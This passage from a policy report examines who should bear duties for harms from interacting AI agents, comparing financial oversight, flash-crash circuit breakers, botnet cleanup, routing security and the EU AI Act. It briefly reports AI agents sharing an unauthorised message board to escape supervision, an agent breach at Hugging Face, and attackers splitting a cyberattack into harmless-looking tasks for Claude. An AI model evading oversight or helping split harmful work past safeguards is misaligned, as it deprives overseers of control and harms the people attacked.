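| 2023 | Either | Neither of the 2019 tests |
| 2026 proposal | Activities; companies only as a fallback | Both 2019 tests again |

In 2019, FSOC gave two reasons for starting with activities. Designating one company could distort competition with its rivals, and existing regulators usually know more about a product than a new supervisor would. The first reason resembles the race between cautious and fast agents, in which customers leave the one provider that shows restraint. But in 2023, FSOC said that giving activities priority made it harder to respond to threats "irrespective of their source".

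The arguments in 2026 are similar. Jonathan Gould, who supervises national banks and sits on FSOC, wants the council to ask whether bank-like regulation would reduce the particular risk a company poses, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The IAA, which represents investment advisers, and other trade groups also support a return to the 2019 approach. Public Citizen and two other campaign groups object in their *Comment to FSOC* that that approach would make dangerous companies harder to designate.

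The proposal also sets a higher threshold for what counts as a threat. In 2023, events qualified if they could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity. Under the proposal, the damage to the wider economy would have to be severe.

The choice of guidance has made little visible difference to designations. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general who oversee the regulators, covers December 2019 to July 2024, which includes both the 2019 and the 2023 guidance. FSOC's designations committee was supposed to meet every quarter but never met during this period, because FSOC had not selected any company for it to consider. Other FSOC committees monitored risks, and perhaps no company deserved designation. Still, a regulator with power over hubs may go many years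 without using it.

FSOC voted unanimously for the new proposal in March 2026. It was still working on the final version on 15 July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), which also mentions an FSOC working group on AI. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026), which covers the September meeting, does not mention the guidance.

The 2019 guidance reserved designation for rare cases, such as a company whose risky products fall outside every financial regulator's authority. That describes AI developers well, but FSOC can designate only companies that mainly do financial business, so it could not designate OpenAI no matter how many banks came to depend on its models.

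### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and recovered most of the loss about 20 minutes later. Staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 pm an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth with each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

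The selling program sold more as trading volume rose, on the assumption that higher volume meant the market could absorb more. In an invented example, investors trade 50,000 contracts in one minute and the program sells 4,500 in the next. If high-frequency traders raise the first minute's volume to 100,000 by trading among themselves, the program sells 9,000, even though no new investor wants to buy.

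Other programs spread the fall from futures to shares by buying the cheaper futures and selling the shares. Many firms' systems then automatically stopped trading, so some orders could be matched only with token quotes that nobody had expected to use. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent.

Testing the selling program on past data would not have revealed the problem, because past prices do not react to new orders. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, so a monitor looking for unusual behaviour by any one of those firms might have found nothing.

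No exchange had data on all the trading in the 2010 flash crash. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had every order for the stock-index futures involved, while more than a dozen exchanges and private trading venues each had part of the trading in shares. Regulators took almost five months to publish their full account, which did not mention the orders of Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. In 2015 US prosecutors charged him with placing huge sell orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the next year. Researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

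Yet the Chicago exchange stopped the fall in futures without knowing the cause. At 2:45:28 its system automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. The pause worked because nearly all trading in that contract took place there. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in shares that were falling fast, but other venues kept trading them.

### Circuit breakers

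A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. The US already had one for the whole share market, but it took effect only if the Dow Jones index fell 10%, and the index was down a little over 9% at its lowest point that day.

Regulators lowered the first threshold to 7% and switched to the broader S&P 500 index. They also introduced pauses for individual shares, which apply on every exchange at once, so traders cannot avoid them by trading elsewhere.

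The market-wide breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of the exchanges and other market participants concluded that the breaker had performed as intended. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because the exchanges were judging their own system and nobody knows what prices would have done without the halts.

Badly designed circuit breakers can make market disruption worse. On 24 August 2015, trading pauses for individual securities triggered 1,278 times. Traders then struggled to price funds that held the paused shares, so pauses that were sensible individually added to the confusion. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that closed trading for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four trading days, and the authorities suspended it. Many observers thought that traders had rushed to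 sell before the breaker could lock them in.

Circuit breakers work on share markets because a sudden fall in a public price is easy to recognise. If two shops' agents raised the price of a kettle by a few per cent over a year, there would be no sudden change to trigger a breaker. An operator of an agent marketplace could pause trading after a sudden jump in prices or in the number of deals, but that would catch only fast-moving harms.

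The harm on 6 May was also largely reversible. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Nagaraj and Lee model irreversible harms, and a pause would come too late for those.

AI agents can also automate more of a trader's work than the programs of 2010 did. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) distinguishes trading algorithms that follow narrow rules from agents that can gather information, weigh it and place orders. A circuit breaker interrupts only the orders. If many agents had drawn the same wrong conclusion from a piece of news, they might sell again as soon as trading resumed. Gong expects most financial agents to work under human supervision in the near future, which makes renewed selling less likely.

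### The consolidated audit trail

In 2012, after the crash, the SEC required the exchanges to build a single record of every order to buy or sell a US share or share option, from when a customer placed it until it was filled or cancelled. This record, the Consolidated Audit Trail, addresses visibility in the same way that pooling providers' logs would, except that the law requires everyone to contribute.

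Even the smallest brokers were due to be reporting by late 2019 under the original timetable. The exchanges dismissed their first contractor that year after it missed deadlines, and brokers began reporting only in 2020. The part that identifies customers came into full use in 2024, 14 years after the crash.

When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it estimated that the industry would spend $2.4 billion to set up the system and $1.7 billion a year on reporting. The budget for the central database alone was close to $250 million for 2025. Exchanges and brokers fought over who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement, partly because the agency had relied on its outdated 2016 cost estimates. Privacy was the other main dispute. Earlier in 2025, the SEC had dropped the requirement to report investors' names, addresses and years of birth.

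The trail lets investigators follow an order across exchanges, which they could not easily do in 2010. It does not prevent a crash, because brokers have until the following morning to report their orders. It covers shares and options but still not futures, where the crash of 6 May began.

A similar record for AI agents would be harder to build, because agents can agree on almost anything in ordinary language and nobody has to register them. An order to buy shares, by contrast, has a standard form, with a price, a quantity and a time, and only registered brokers can send one to an exchange.

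### Supervising the suppliers of banks

The EU and the UK have recently extended central duties to the technology companies that financial firms depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Every bank, insurer and investment firm it covers must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and submit it to the authorities. The authorities use these registers to identify suppliers critical to the whole sector.

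The registers help with common-cause harm in a way that a provider's logs do not. A supervisor with registers from all hundred insurers could see that their claims agents all ran on the same model, if the registers went far enough down the supply chain to list the model and not just the software company that built it into its product.

European authorities published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. It has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on it, but several listed companies sell access to AI models, so supervisors can examine some AI services as part of a cloud company's business.

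A European overseer can demand information from a critical supplier, inspect its premises and recommend changes. If the supplier does not cooperate with an information request or inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The overseer cannot force the supplier to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service, which would be drastic if the banks had no alternative supplier.

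The UK's regime for "critical third parties" also took effect in January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers fall under it, and the financial regulators then set rules for them on testing and reporting incidents. In October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services disrupted several British banks. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had still not designated any suppliers, and urged it to designate the main AI and cloud suppliers.

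Both regimes are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but a failure in 2024 shows the kind of problem they have to deal with. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet installed it. The others needed repair by hand, one at a time. Testing the update properly before release would have prevented the harm, and only CrowdStrike could have done that.

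Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, use this outage as an example of relying on too few suppliers. They wrote the paper for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. They share the concern about common-cause harm and say the usual stress tests would not capture it well, because those tests track what banks owe each other, not which software they share.

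However, they rank the difficulty of monitoring AI systems above concentration. Even developers may not accurately understand how their own systems behave, and the main developers are outside financial supervisors' reach. They also do not regard less concentration as a simple remedy, since decentralised open-source models could escape oversight and create risks that are hard to predict. Their proposals therefore go well beyond duties on suppliers, and include stronger circuit breakers, labels on financial products that use AI, and rules that make both providers and users bear some of the losses.

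Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, doubt that a regulator can put the full burden on any one company in the chain, since none has complete information. A bank that uses an agent, for example, may never learn of weaknesses that the model's developer knows about. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but also give duties to the developers and integrators that help create the risk. Microsoft, which is among the companies that would gain duties, funded the research.

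### Botnets and internet providers

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, often to send spam or overload websites. The computers' owners may not notice, and they have little reason to check because most of the damage falls on strangers. Internet service providers are therefore obvious candidates for hub duties, since they know which customer is behind a connection and can restrict it.

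In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) measured how infected machines were distributed across internet providers. They traced the machines that sent messages to a spam trap, a set of email addresses that exist only to attract spam. The networks of just 50 providers, out of tens of thousands, contained about half of the infected machines. Most of the 50 were well-known companies, not rogue operators. Infections differed by as much as a hundredfold between providers of similar size, which suggests that a provider's own policies matter. The trap missed infected machines that did not send spam, so these figures cover only part of the problem.

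Concentration made it possible for providers to make a difference, but did not guarantee that they would. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, set up national programmes in which providers or support centres helped customers clean their machines. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) looked for the effect of such programmes on Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of computers since 2008.

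Conficker infections were unusually easy to observe. Security companies and domain registries had taken over the web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions, so researchers had a record of infected machines around the world. The criminals had lost control of the botnet. Even so, about a million machines were still infected six years later, and countries with national programmes had not cleaned up measurably faster than the rest. Conficker was doing little visible damage by then, so providers may have given it low priority.

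Firmer action has worked better. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with an internet provider whose customers had devices infected by Mirai, a botnet of cameras, recorders and similar equipment. The provider quarantined some customers, limiting their connection to a page that explained how to remove the infection. It emailed others and sent nothing to a control group.

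Within two weeks, 92% of the quarantined customers had got rid of the infection. But 58% to 74% of infections also disappeared when nobody told the customer, perhaps because restarting a device removes Mirai. The quarantine therefore added roughly 20 to 35 percentage points to the removal rate. The emails had no detectable effect compared with doing nothing. The study covered only 220 customers, all from one provider.

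Payment companies proved to be another effective point of control. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. A handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the medicines, counterfeit goods and software advertised this way. In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy and colleagues found that sellers had great trouble replacing a bank account that was closed after a brand owner complained. Outsiders made test purchases and told the banks and card networks which accounts to close, so the banks and networks did not need to see any spam themselves.

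Misbehavior is easier to recognize in an infected computer than in an AI agent. There is no good reason for a computer to send mail to a spam trap, but an agent that matches a competitor's price may be doing what its owner legally wants. A household also cannot easily change internet provider during a quarantine, while a company can switch to another AI model in an afternoon.

### Routing without a central operator

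No company or authority runs the internet's routing. Tens of thousands of networks announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcements on. The system they use, the Border Gateway Protocol, originally had no way to check whether an announcement was true. In February 2008 Pakistan's national telecoms company tried to block YouTube inside the country by announcing a false route to it. The announcement leaked abroad through a larger network in Hong Kong, and much of the world could not reach YouTube for about two hours.

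The main remedy needs two steps. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks reject announcements that contradict the record. Both steps are voluntary in most countries. The standards for the records date from 2012, but the share of routes with a valid record did not pass half until May 2024, as Madory and Snijders reported in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*.

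Rejecting false routes has spread less evenly. *RoVista* (2023), a study by Li, Lin and colleagues, measured about 28,000 networks and found that 12.3% had full protection, though nearly 64% benefited at least partly. Many small networks benefit without doing anything because the large carriers that connect them reject false routes. Madory has estimated that such filtering cuts the spread of a false route by half to two thirds.

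Even a system without a central operator has hubs of a kind, and much of the progress came when a few of them acted. In 2024 the US communications regulator, the FCC, proposed that the nine largest American broadband providers report on their routing security every quarter. The signed records also depend on five regional registries, which creates a new weak point. In January 2024 someone got into Orange Spain's account at the European registry, published false records for its addresses, and cut off many of its customers for several hours.

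Adoption worked as well as it did because the check is simple. A network compares an announcement with a record and gets a clear answer, without having to judge anyone's intentions. The closest equivalent for AI agents is a signature showing whose agent is making a request. It can be used to detect an impostor, but it doesn't show whether two properly identified agents have formed a cartel.

### When central duties worked

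Central actors did not need to understand an interaction to stop it, but they did need a reliable sign that something was wrong, either from their own systems or from someone else. The Chicago exchange reacted to a price, and the banks reacted to a list of accounts. Good information was not always enough, since the record of Conficker infections was about as complete as could be hoped for and had little effect.

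A duty also had to bind everyone customers could turn to instead. When the New York exchange slowed trading on its own, traders were free to go elsewhere. Pauses in share trading became effective across the market once they applied on every exchange. For AI, this is easiest to arrange where one marketplace hosts all the trading, and hardest where companies can run a downloaded model themselves.

The hub also had to be able to get the harm repaired. Quarantining customers got more devices cleaned up than emailing them did, because customers could not ignore a quarantine. CrowdStrike could withdraw its update in little over an hour but could not repair the computers that had already installed it. When thousands of separate users must make the repair, central duties are most likely to work if they apply before release.

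Finally, these powers work only if someone uses them. FSOC kept its authority over large companies through three versions of its guidance, but it has not designated a company since 2014. The British Treasury had named no critical suppliers a year after its regime began. Internet providers had known for years, or could have found out, which customers' machines were infected, but most had little to gain from telling those customers.

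## Who is held responsible now: current law and expert surveys

American financial supervisors cannot designate OpenAI, no matter how many banks use its models, but other laws now apply directly to large AI developers. The most detailed is the EU's AI Act, which also places duties on companies further down the supply chain. However, the Act leaves nobody clearly responsible for some harms that emerge from AI interaction.

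### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The Act's heaviest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by fining a provider or making it restrict or withdraw a model.

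The EU AI Act defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on those models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that this definition contradicts decades of finance research, which traces systemic risk to how institutions interact rather than to the properties of any one institution. They name interactions among agents as one risk the Act overlooks.

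The definition affects whether Article 55 covers price collusion. The software at German petrol stations was far simpler than a language model, so a provider could argue that keeping prices high is not specific to advanced models and is therefore not covered. The AI Office could reply that language models can keep prices high where simpler software usually does not, as in one of the set-ups that Bichler and colleagues tested.

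The definition also fits common-cause harm badly. A threshold based on computing power picks out capable models, but the damage from a shared fault depends on how many companies use the model. Hacker and colleagues warn that the Act may miss small systems built deeply into critical infrastructure while catching large models that few institutions rely on. The Commission can add models below the threshold, and one of its criteria is reach, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But Hacker and colleagues point out that these criteria remain tied to a definition that covers only the most advanced models. If the hundred insurers' shared model were small and two years old, its provider might have no Article 55 duties.

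### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act states these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice, which providers can choose to sign, spells them out. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that providers who follow the Code are presumed to comply, while others must show in their own way that they do.

Every provider that follows the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's list of possible sources includes coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems. The provider must test the model as people will use it, for example in an agent that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must hold the model back or restrict it until better safeguards are in place.

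This is the closest EU law comes to requiring the group tests that the pricing experiments support, but it still falls some way short. Providers should consider collusion, but one that decides price collusion doesn't meet the legal definition of systemic risk apparently need not do anything more about it. The Code applies more firmly to agents that help each other escape supervision, such as the 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared an unauthorised message board, because such behaviour comes under loss of control.

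According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires a provider to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them must get enough staff, money, computing power and information. This is close to Thompson's proposal that organisations appoint particular people to watch for structural failures.

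Such a rule targets the kind of lapse that preceded the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI's staff let the test continue despite an early alert. OpenAI had signed the Code in 2025, but this did not prevent the lapse. The breach came a few weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and it is too early to know whether the threat of a fine will help prevent similar lapses.

Enforcement will also depend on the AI Office's staffing. In late 2025 the office had about 125 people in six units, some of which work on promoting AI rather than enforcing the rules. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Gardhouse and colleagues compare the office with METR, a private evaluation group whose 30 employees work almost entirely on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models. METR offers technical staff $200,000 to $340,000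 a year, while senior technical posts at the AI Office pay $52,000 to $109,000.

### Duties further down the supply chain

The Act divides the other duties by role. Most of them apply only to "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components of regulated products or systems for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment or justice.

| Role | Example | Main duties under the Act |
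| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | OpenAI | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents |
| Provider of a high-risk system | A firm that sells insurers an agent for pricing health cover | Manage risks, make the system accurate and robust, report serious incidents |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | The insurer | Follow the instructions, have people oversee the system, keep its logs, tell the provider about serious incidents |
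| Maker of a tool that agents use | The publisher of a payment server | No role of its own; at most, duties under a contract with a system provider |

Neither agent in the hinge purchase is high-risk, because buying hinges is not on the list of high-risk uses. Setting the price of a kettle is not on it either. Competition law does not clearly fill that gap, since it forbids companies from agreeing on prices or knowingly coordinating them but allows them to respond independently to a rival's price.

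In the gym example, a member's attendance records pass through a fitness app and a data broker to an insurer, which raises the member's premium. Pricing health insurance is on the high-risk list, so the insurer's agent is high-risk, but the booking agent and the fitness app's agent probably are not. The supplier of the insurer's agent must therefore manage the risks of a system whose harmful input comes from companies with no matching duty. Data protection law applies to all of these companies, but in this example each transfer has a legal basis.

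One duty does mention interaction, requiring high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise "due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". The duty would help if one supplier's agent crashed whenever it received an unusual message from another supplier's agent. It does less for strategic harm, in which the agents can reach a bad joint outcome without either making an error.

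Many agents have no fixed purpose, so it is hard to say in advance whether they are high-risk. Draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material suggests such uses are feasible. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for those in the eight areas and August 2028 for those in regulated products.

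### Who depends on whom

Gardhouse and colleagues find a weakness in this division of duties that more precise definitions would not fix. The Act assumes that downstream companies can manage risks using what upstream companies tell them. A firm building the insurance agent must judge how the underlying model will behave, although only the model's provider has tested it in depth. The provider cannot foresee every risk that appears once someone gives the model particular tools and permissions. If the provider's disclosures are too late or too general, the downstream firm can't properly carry out its duty.

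A recent amendment helps in one situation, when a company adapts someone else's system so that it becomes high-risk. The company then takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider must cooperate by supplying technical documents, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. But the original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk uses.

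The Act leaves a larger gap for tool makers. The publishers of the tool servers in Stein's study are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. It relies mainly on contracts between suppliers and the providers of high-risk systems, and it exempts most free and open-source tools even from that. Suppose a popular payment server sometimes sends the same payment twice, and agents running on four companies' models all use it. The publisher can repair the server but has no direct duty to do so under the AI Act, and none of the model providers can repair it. Other laws may apply, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for commercial software.

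The AI Act gives victims no right to sue, so they have to rely on other laws. One of these is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers of defective software liable without proof of carelessness. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider how a product can be expected to work with other products connected to it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them. But the directive covers only harm to individuals, such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't compensate shoppers who paid too much for a kettle or a furniture maker whose hinge deal fell through.

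### Reporting incidents with more than one cause

The EU AI Act has two separate duties to report incidents. Providers of models with systemic risk must report to the AI Office, and *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

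The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and accepted comments until 7 November 2025. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that the draft assumes one system fails on one occasion, so it would miss harms that build up as systems react to each other, such as the rise in German petrol prices and the 2010 flash crash. Two of the three work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on interacting agents.

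However, better guidance would not make most of their examples reportable. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and neither petrol pricing nor share trading is on the list of eight high-risk areas. Legislators would have to extend that list.

The criticism is stronger when both systems are high-risk. Suppose one supplier's system ranks emergency calls and another's dispatches ambulances. Each keeps adjusting to the other's decisions, and an ambulance arrives too late. The Act's definition covers incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly", which could include a harm with two causes. But if the guidance is for suppliers to look for a failure in their own product, each may find that its system worked as designed and report nothing.

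Fernández Ashman and colleagues also cite a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers divided the work into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's model Claude, and no single task would clearly count as a reportable event under the draft. Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents, which narrows this gap, since a provider that receives all the tasks can put them together. If the attackers had spread the tasks over several companies' models, each provider might have seen too few to recognise an incident.

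The draft guidance does not seem to have been finalized. The law firm Latham & Watkins had expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is less urgent now that the high-risk duties have been postponed. The Commission has gone further with reports from model providers. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it has published a template for these reports and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reduce companies' reluctance to report, which participants complained about in the workshops described by Rao and colleagues.

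In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Even a complete set of reports would help little if each stayed with a different authority. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already submit under the Act. Fernández Ashman and colleagues would also let users, researchers and whistleblowers report incidents. Such reports could matter most for harms that providers have little reason to look for, such as slightly raised prices.

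### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brought OpenAI under a second set of hub duties. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows this once a service has 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. The test depends on how many people use the service, not on how capable the model is. Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does.

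According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It will have to assess and reduce the spread of illegal content and risks to elections, public security, minors, fundamental rights and users' well-being. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* adds that OpenAI must do this every year, and again before it introduces any function likely to have a critical effect on these risks.

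The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say it is unclear whether the duties extend to conversations that involve no search. The Commission's designation of Snapchat, for example, covers the social network but not private messages. But OpenAI must also assess systems "related" to the search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one.

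The designation also leaves out the models that OpenAI sells to other companies for their agents. It therefore does not benefit the furniture maker's buying agent, which runs on one of those models.

The most useful part of the designation for addressing interaction harms may be access to data. Approved researchers can ask OpenAI for data to study systemic risks and to check whether its countermeasures work. Consumer protection is among the rights the law lists, so researchers might be able to find out whether ChatGPT favours whichever seller answers first, as shopping agents did in the Magentic Marketplace simulation. But they would see only OpenAI's half of any exchange with a seller's agent.

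### Laws that apply only to developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's similar RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Neither law imposes duties on deployers.

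SB 53 covers few of the harms that emerge from AI interaction. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the kinds of conduct the law lists, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. A much larger version of the Hugging Face breach could qualify. Pricing agents that cost shoppers $5 billion over ten years would not, because the harm would not come from a single incident and the law does not list high prices.

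Gardhouse and colleagues see an advantage in basing duties on the developer, because regulators then do not have to predict how people will use each model. The drawback is that smaller companies can also build or deploy highly capable agents.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, makes the fullest case for this approach. It proposes regulating large developers as organisations once they pass a threshold such as a set level of annual spending on AI research and development. Computing thresholds go out of date as training methods change, and some dangers come from what a company does rather than from any model it sells, such as guarding its secrets badly or using powerful models internally before release. The Hugging Face breach later illustrated the danger of internal use, since the agents came from an internal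 test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not replace rules on particular uses of AI, and that it would work less well if small companies could build equally powerful models. Their argument is also about risks that one developer creates through its own conduct, so it gives less reason to think that regulating four large developers one by one would control what their customers' agents do to each other.

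British regulators instead keep responsibility with deployers in their joint statement of 30 October 2026. In the hinge purchase, the deployers would be the furniture maker and the supplier, who know what they told their agents to do and can insist on human approval before signing. The rule is sensible when a buying agent signs a contract at a loss. It works less well for common-cause harm, because an insurer that deploys a flawed model cannot tell that its competitors use the same one.

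### What experts think

Many experts would place responsibility further up the chain than the British regulators do. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

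For each risk they knew about, the experts rated seven groups from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) each received a median rating of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3. Companies that supply computing power, cloud services or data received comparatively low ratings.

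The experts' comments help explain the survey results. One compared AI developers to social media companies, saying that individuals are responsible for sharing false information but platforms are "the best point of intervention". Another, writing about discrimination, compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that if the law held manufacturers more responsible than users for stabbings, manufacturers would end up making only blunt knives.

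The right comparison depends on how much of the harm results from choices made after the model leaves its developer. The first comparison fits better when every customer inherits the same fault. Price collusion is closer to the knife, since so much depends on how a shop sets up its agent. Even here the knife comparison has a weakness, because a shop can't choose how its competitor's agent is set up.

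"Multi-agent risks" were one of the 24 kinds, and 109 of the experts listed them as an area of expertise. The category included conflict, collusion, cascading failures and security weaknesses. A single rating for a category this broad cannot show whether experts would hold one group responsible for a shared fault and another for price collusion.

Saeri and colleagues use this category to illustrate a disagreement that more data would not settle. How responsible someone holds infrastructure providers for multi-agent risks depends partly on how much weight they give distant causes compared with immediate ones. One expert rated these companies highly responsible because much of the traffic between agents and tools passes through their services, where they could require proof of who sent each sensitive request. Another saw multi-agent systems mainly as a catalyst for other risks, which separate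 safeguards could address.

The survey provides little evidence about the other candidate hubs. None of its seven groups was specifically for agent marketplaces, payment networks or tool registries, so experts had no clear way to say that a marketplace should bear more responsibility than a model developer. The infrastructure group also combined suppliers of data with suppliers of computing power, although Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two have different responsibilities.

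More importantly, the ratings do not show that developers can control these risks. The survey defined responsibility as a blend of an actor's obligation to address a risk, its capability to do so, and its causal influence on the harm. Saeri and colleagues concede that they did not ask about these separately. One expert might give developers a 5 because they have the skills to prevent a harm, and another because they profit from the models and ought to pay. A third might believe that developers should deal with price collusion but largely can't, and still give them a 4. Critics of hub duties could accept all three ratings and keep their objection, which concerns only capability.

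The sample also limits what we can conclude from the ratings. The researchers invited 826 people, of whom 163 took part, and found the rest through an open form and professional networks. People worried about AI may have been more likely to join. About 79% came from Europe or North America, and only nine said they worked for a leading AI company. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though it had no influence over the results. The bank is a large deployer of AI, so it has some interest in developers being held responsible.

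The experts did not want to rely on developers' goodwill. Saeri and colleagues note that a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden while everyone else shares the benefit, and that competing developers may also be tempted to lobby for weaker rules. Developers and governments, the two groups with the highest ratings, could then fail together. Saeri and colleagues propose keeping the main responsibility with these two groups while giving deployers, infrastructure providers and users duties as extra layers of protection. They did not ask the experts which duties would work or what they would cost.

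## Duties spread across all participants, compared with central duties

The extra duties that Saeri and colleagues propose for deployers and users could cover agents that hubs cannot observe. If the hinge supplier runs its selling agent on a downloaded model, no provider has a record of what the agent did, but the law could still require the supplier to keep one.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) set out three measures that later proposals have developed: identifiers that show which agent is acting, monitoring while the agent works, and activity logs for later investigation. The paper assessed these as options and did not call for governments to impose them immediately. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by some of the same researchers a year later, added certificates for agents, systems for reporting incidents and ways to undo an agent's actions.

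### Identifiers and proof of authority

An agent's identifier could work much like a car's number plate, which can be traced to a driver only through a registry. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that an intermediary could hold the name of an agent's owner and reveal it only when necessary, such as in a criminal investigation. Identifiers also need not cover everything an agent does. Chan and colleagues think that a purchase may merit one, but that tying every mouse click to an owner is probably not feasible.

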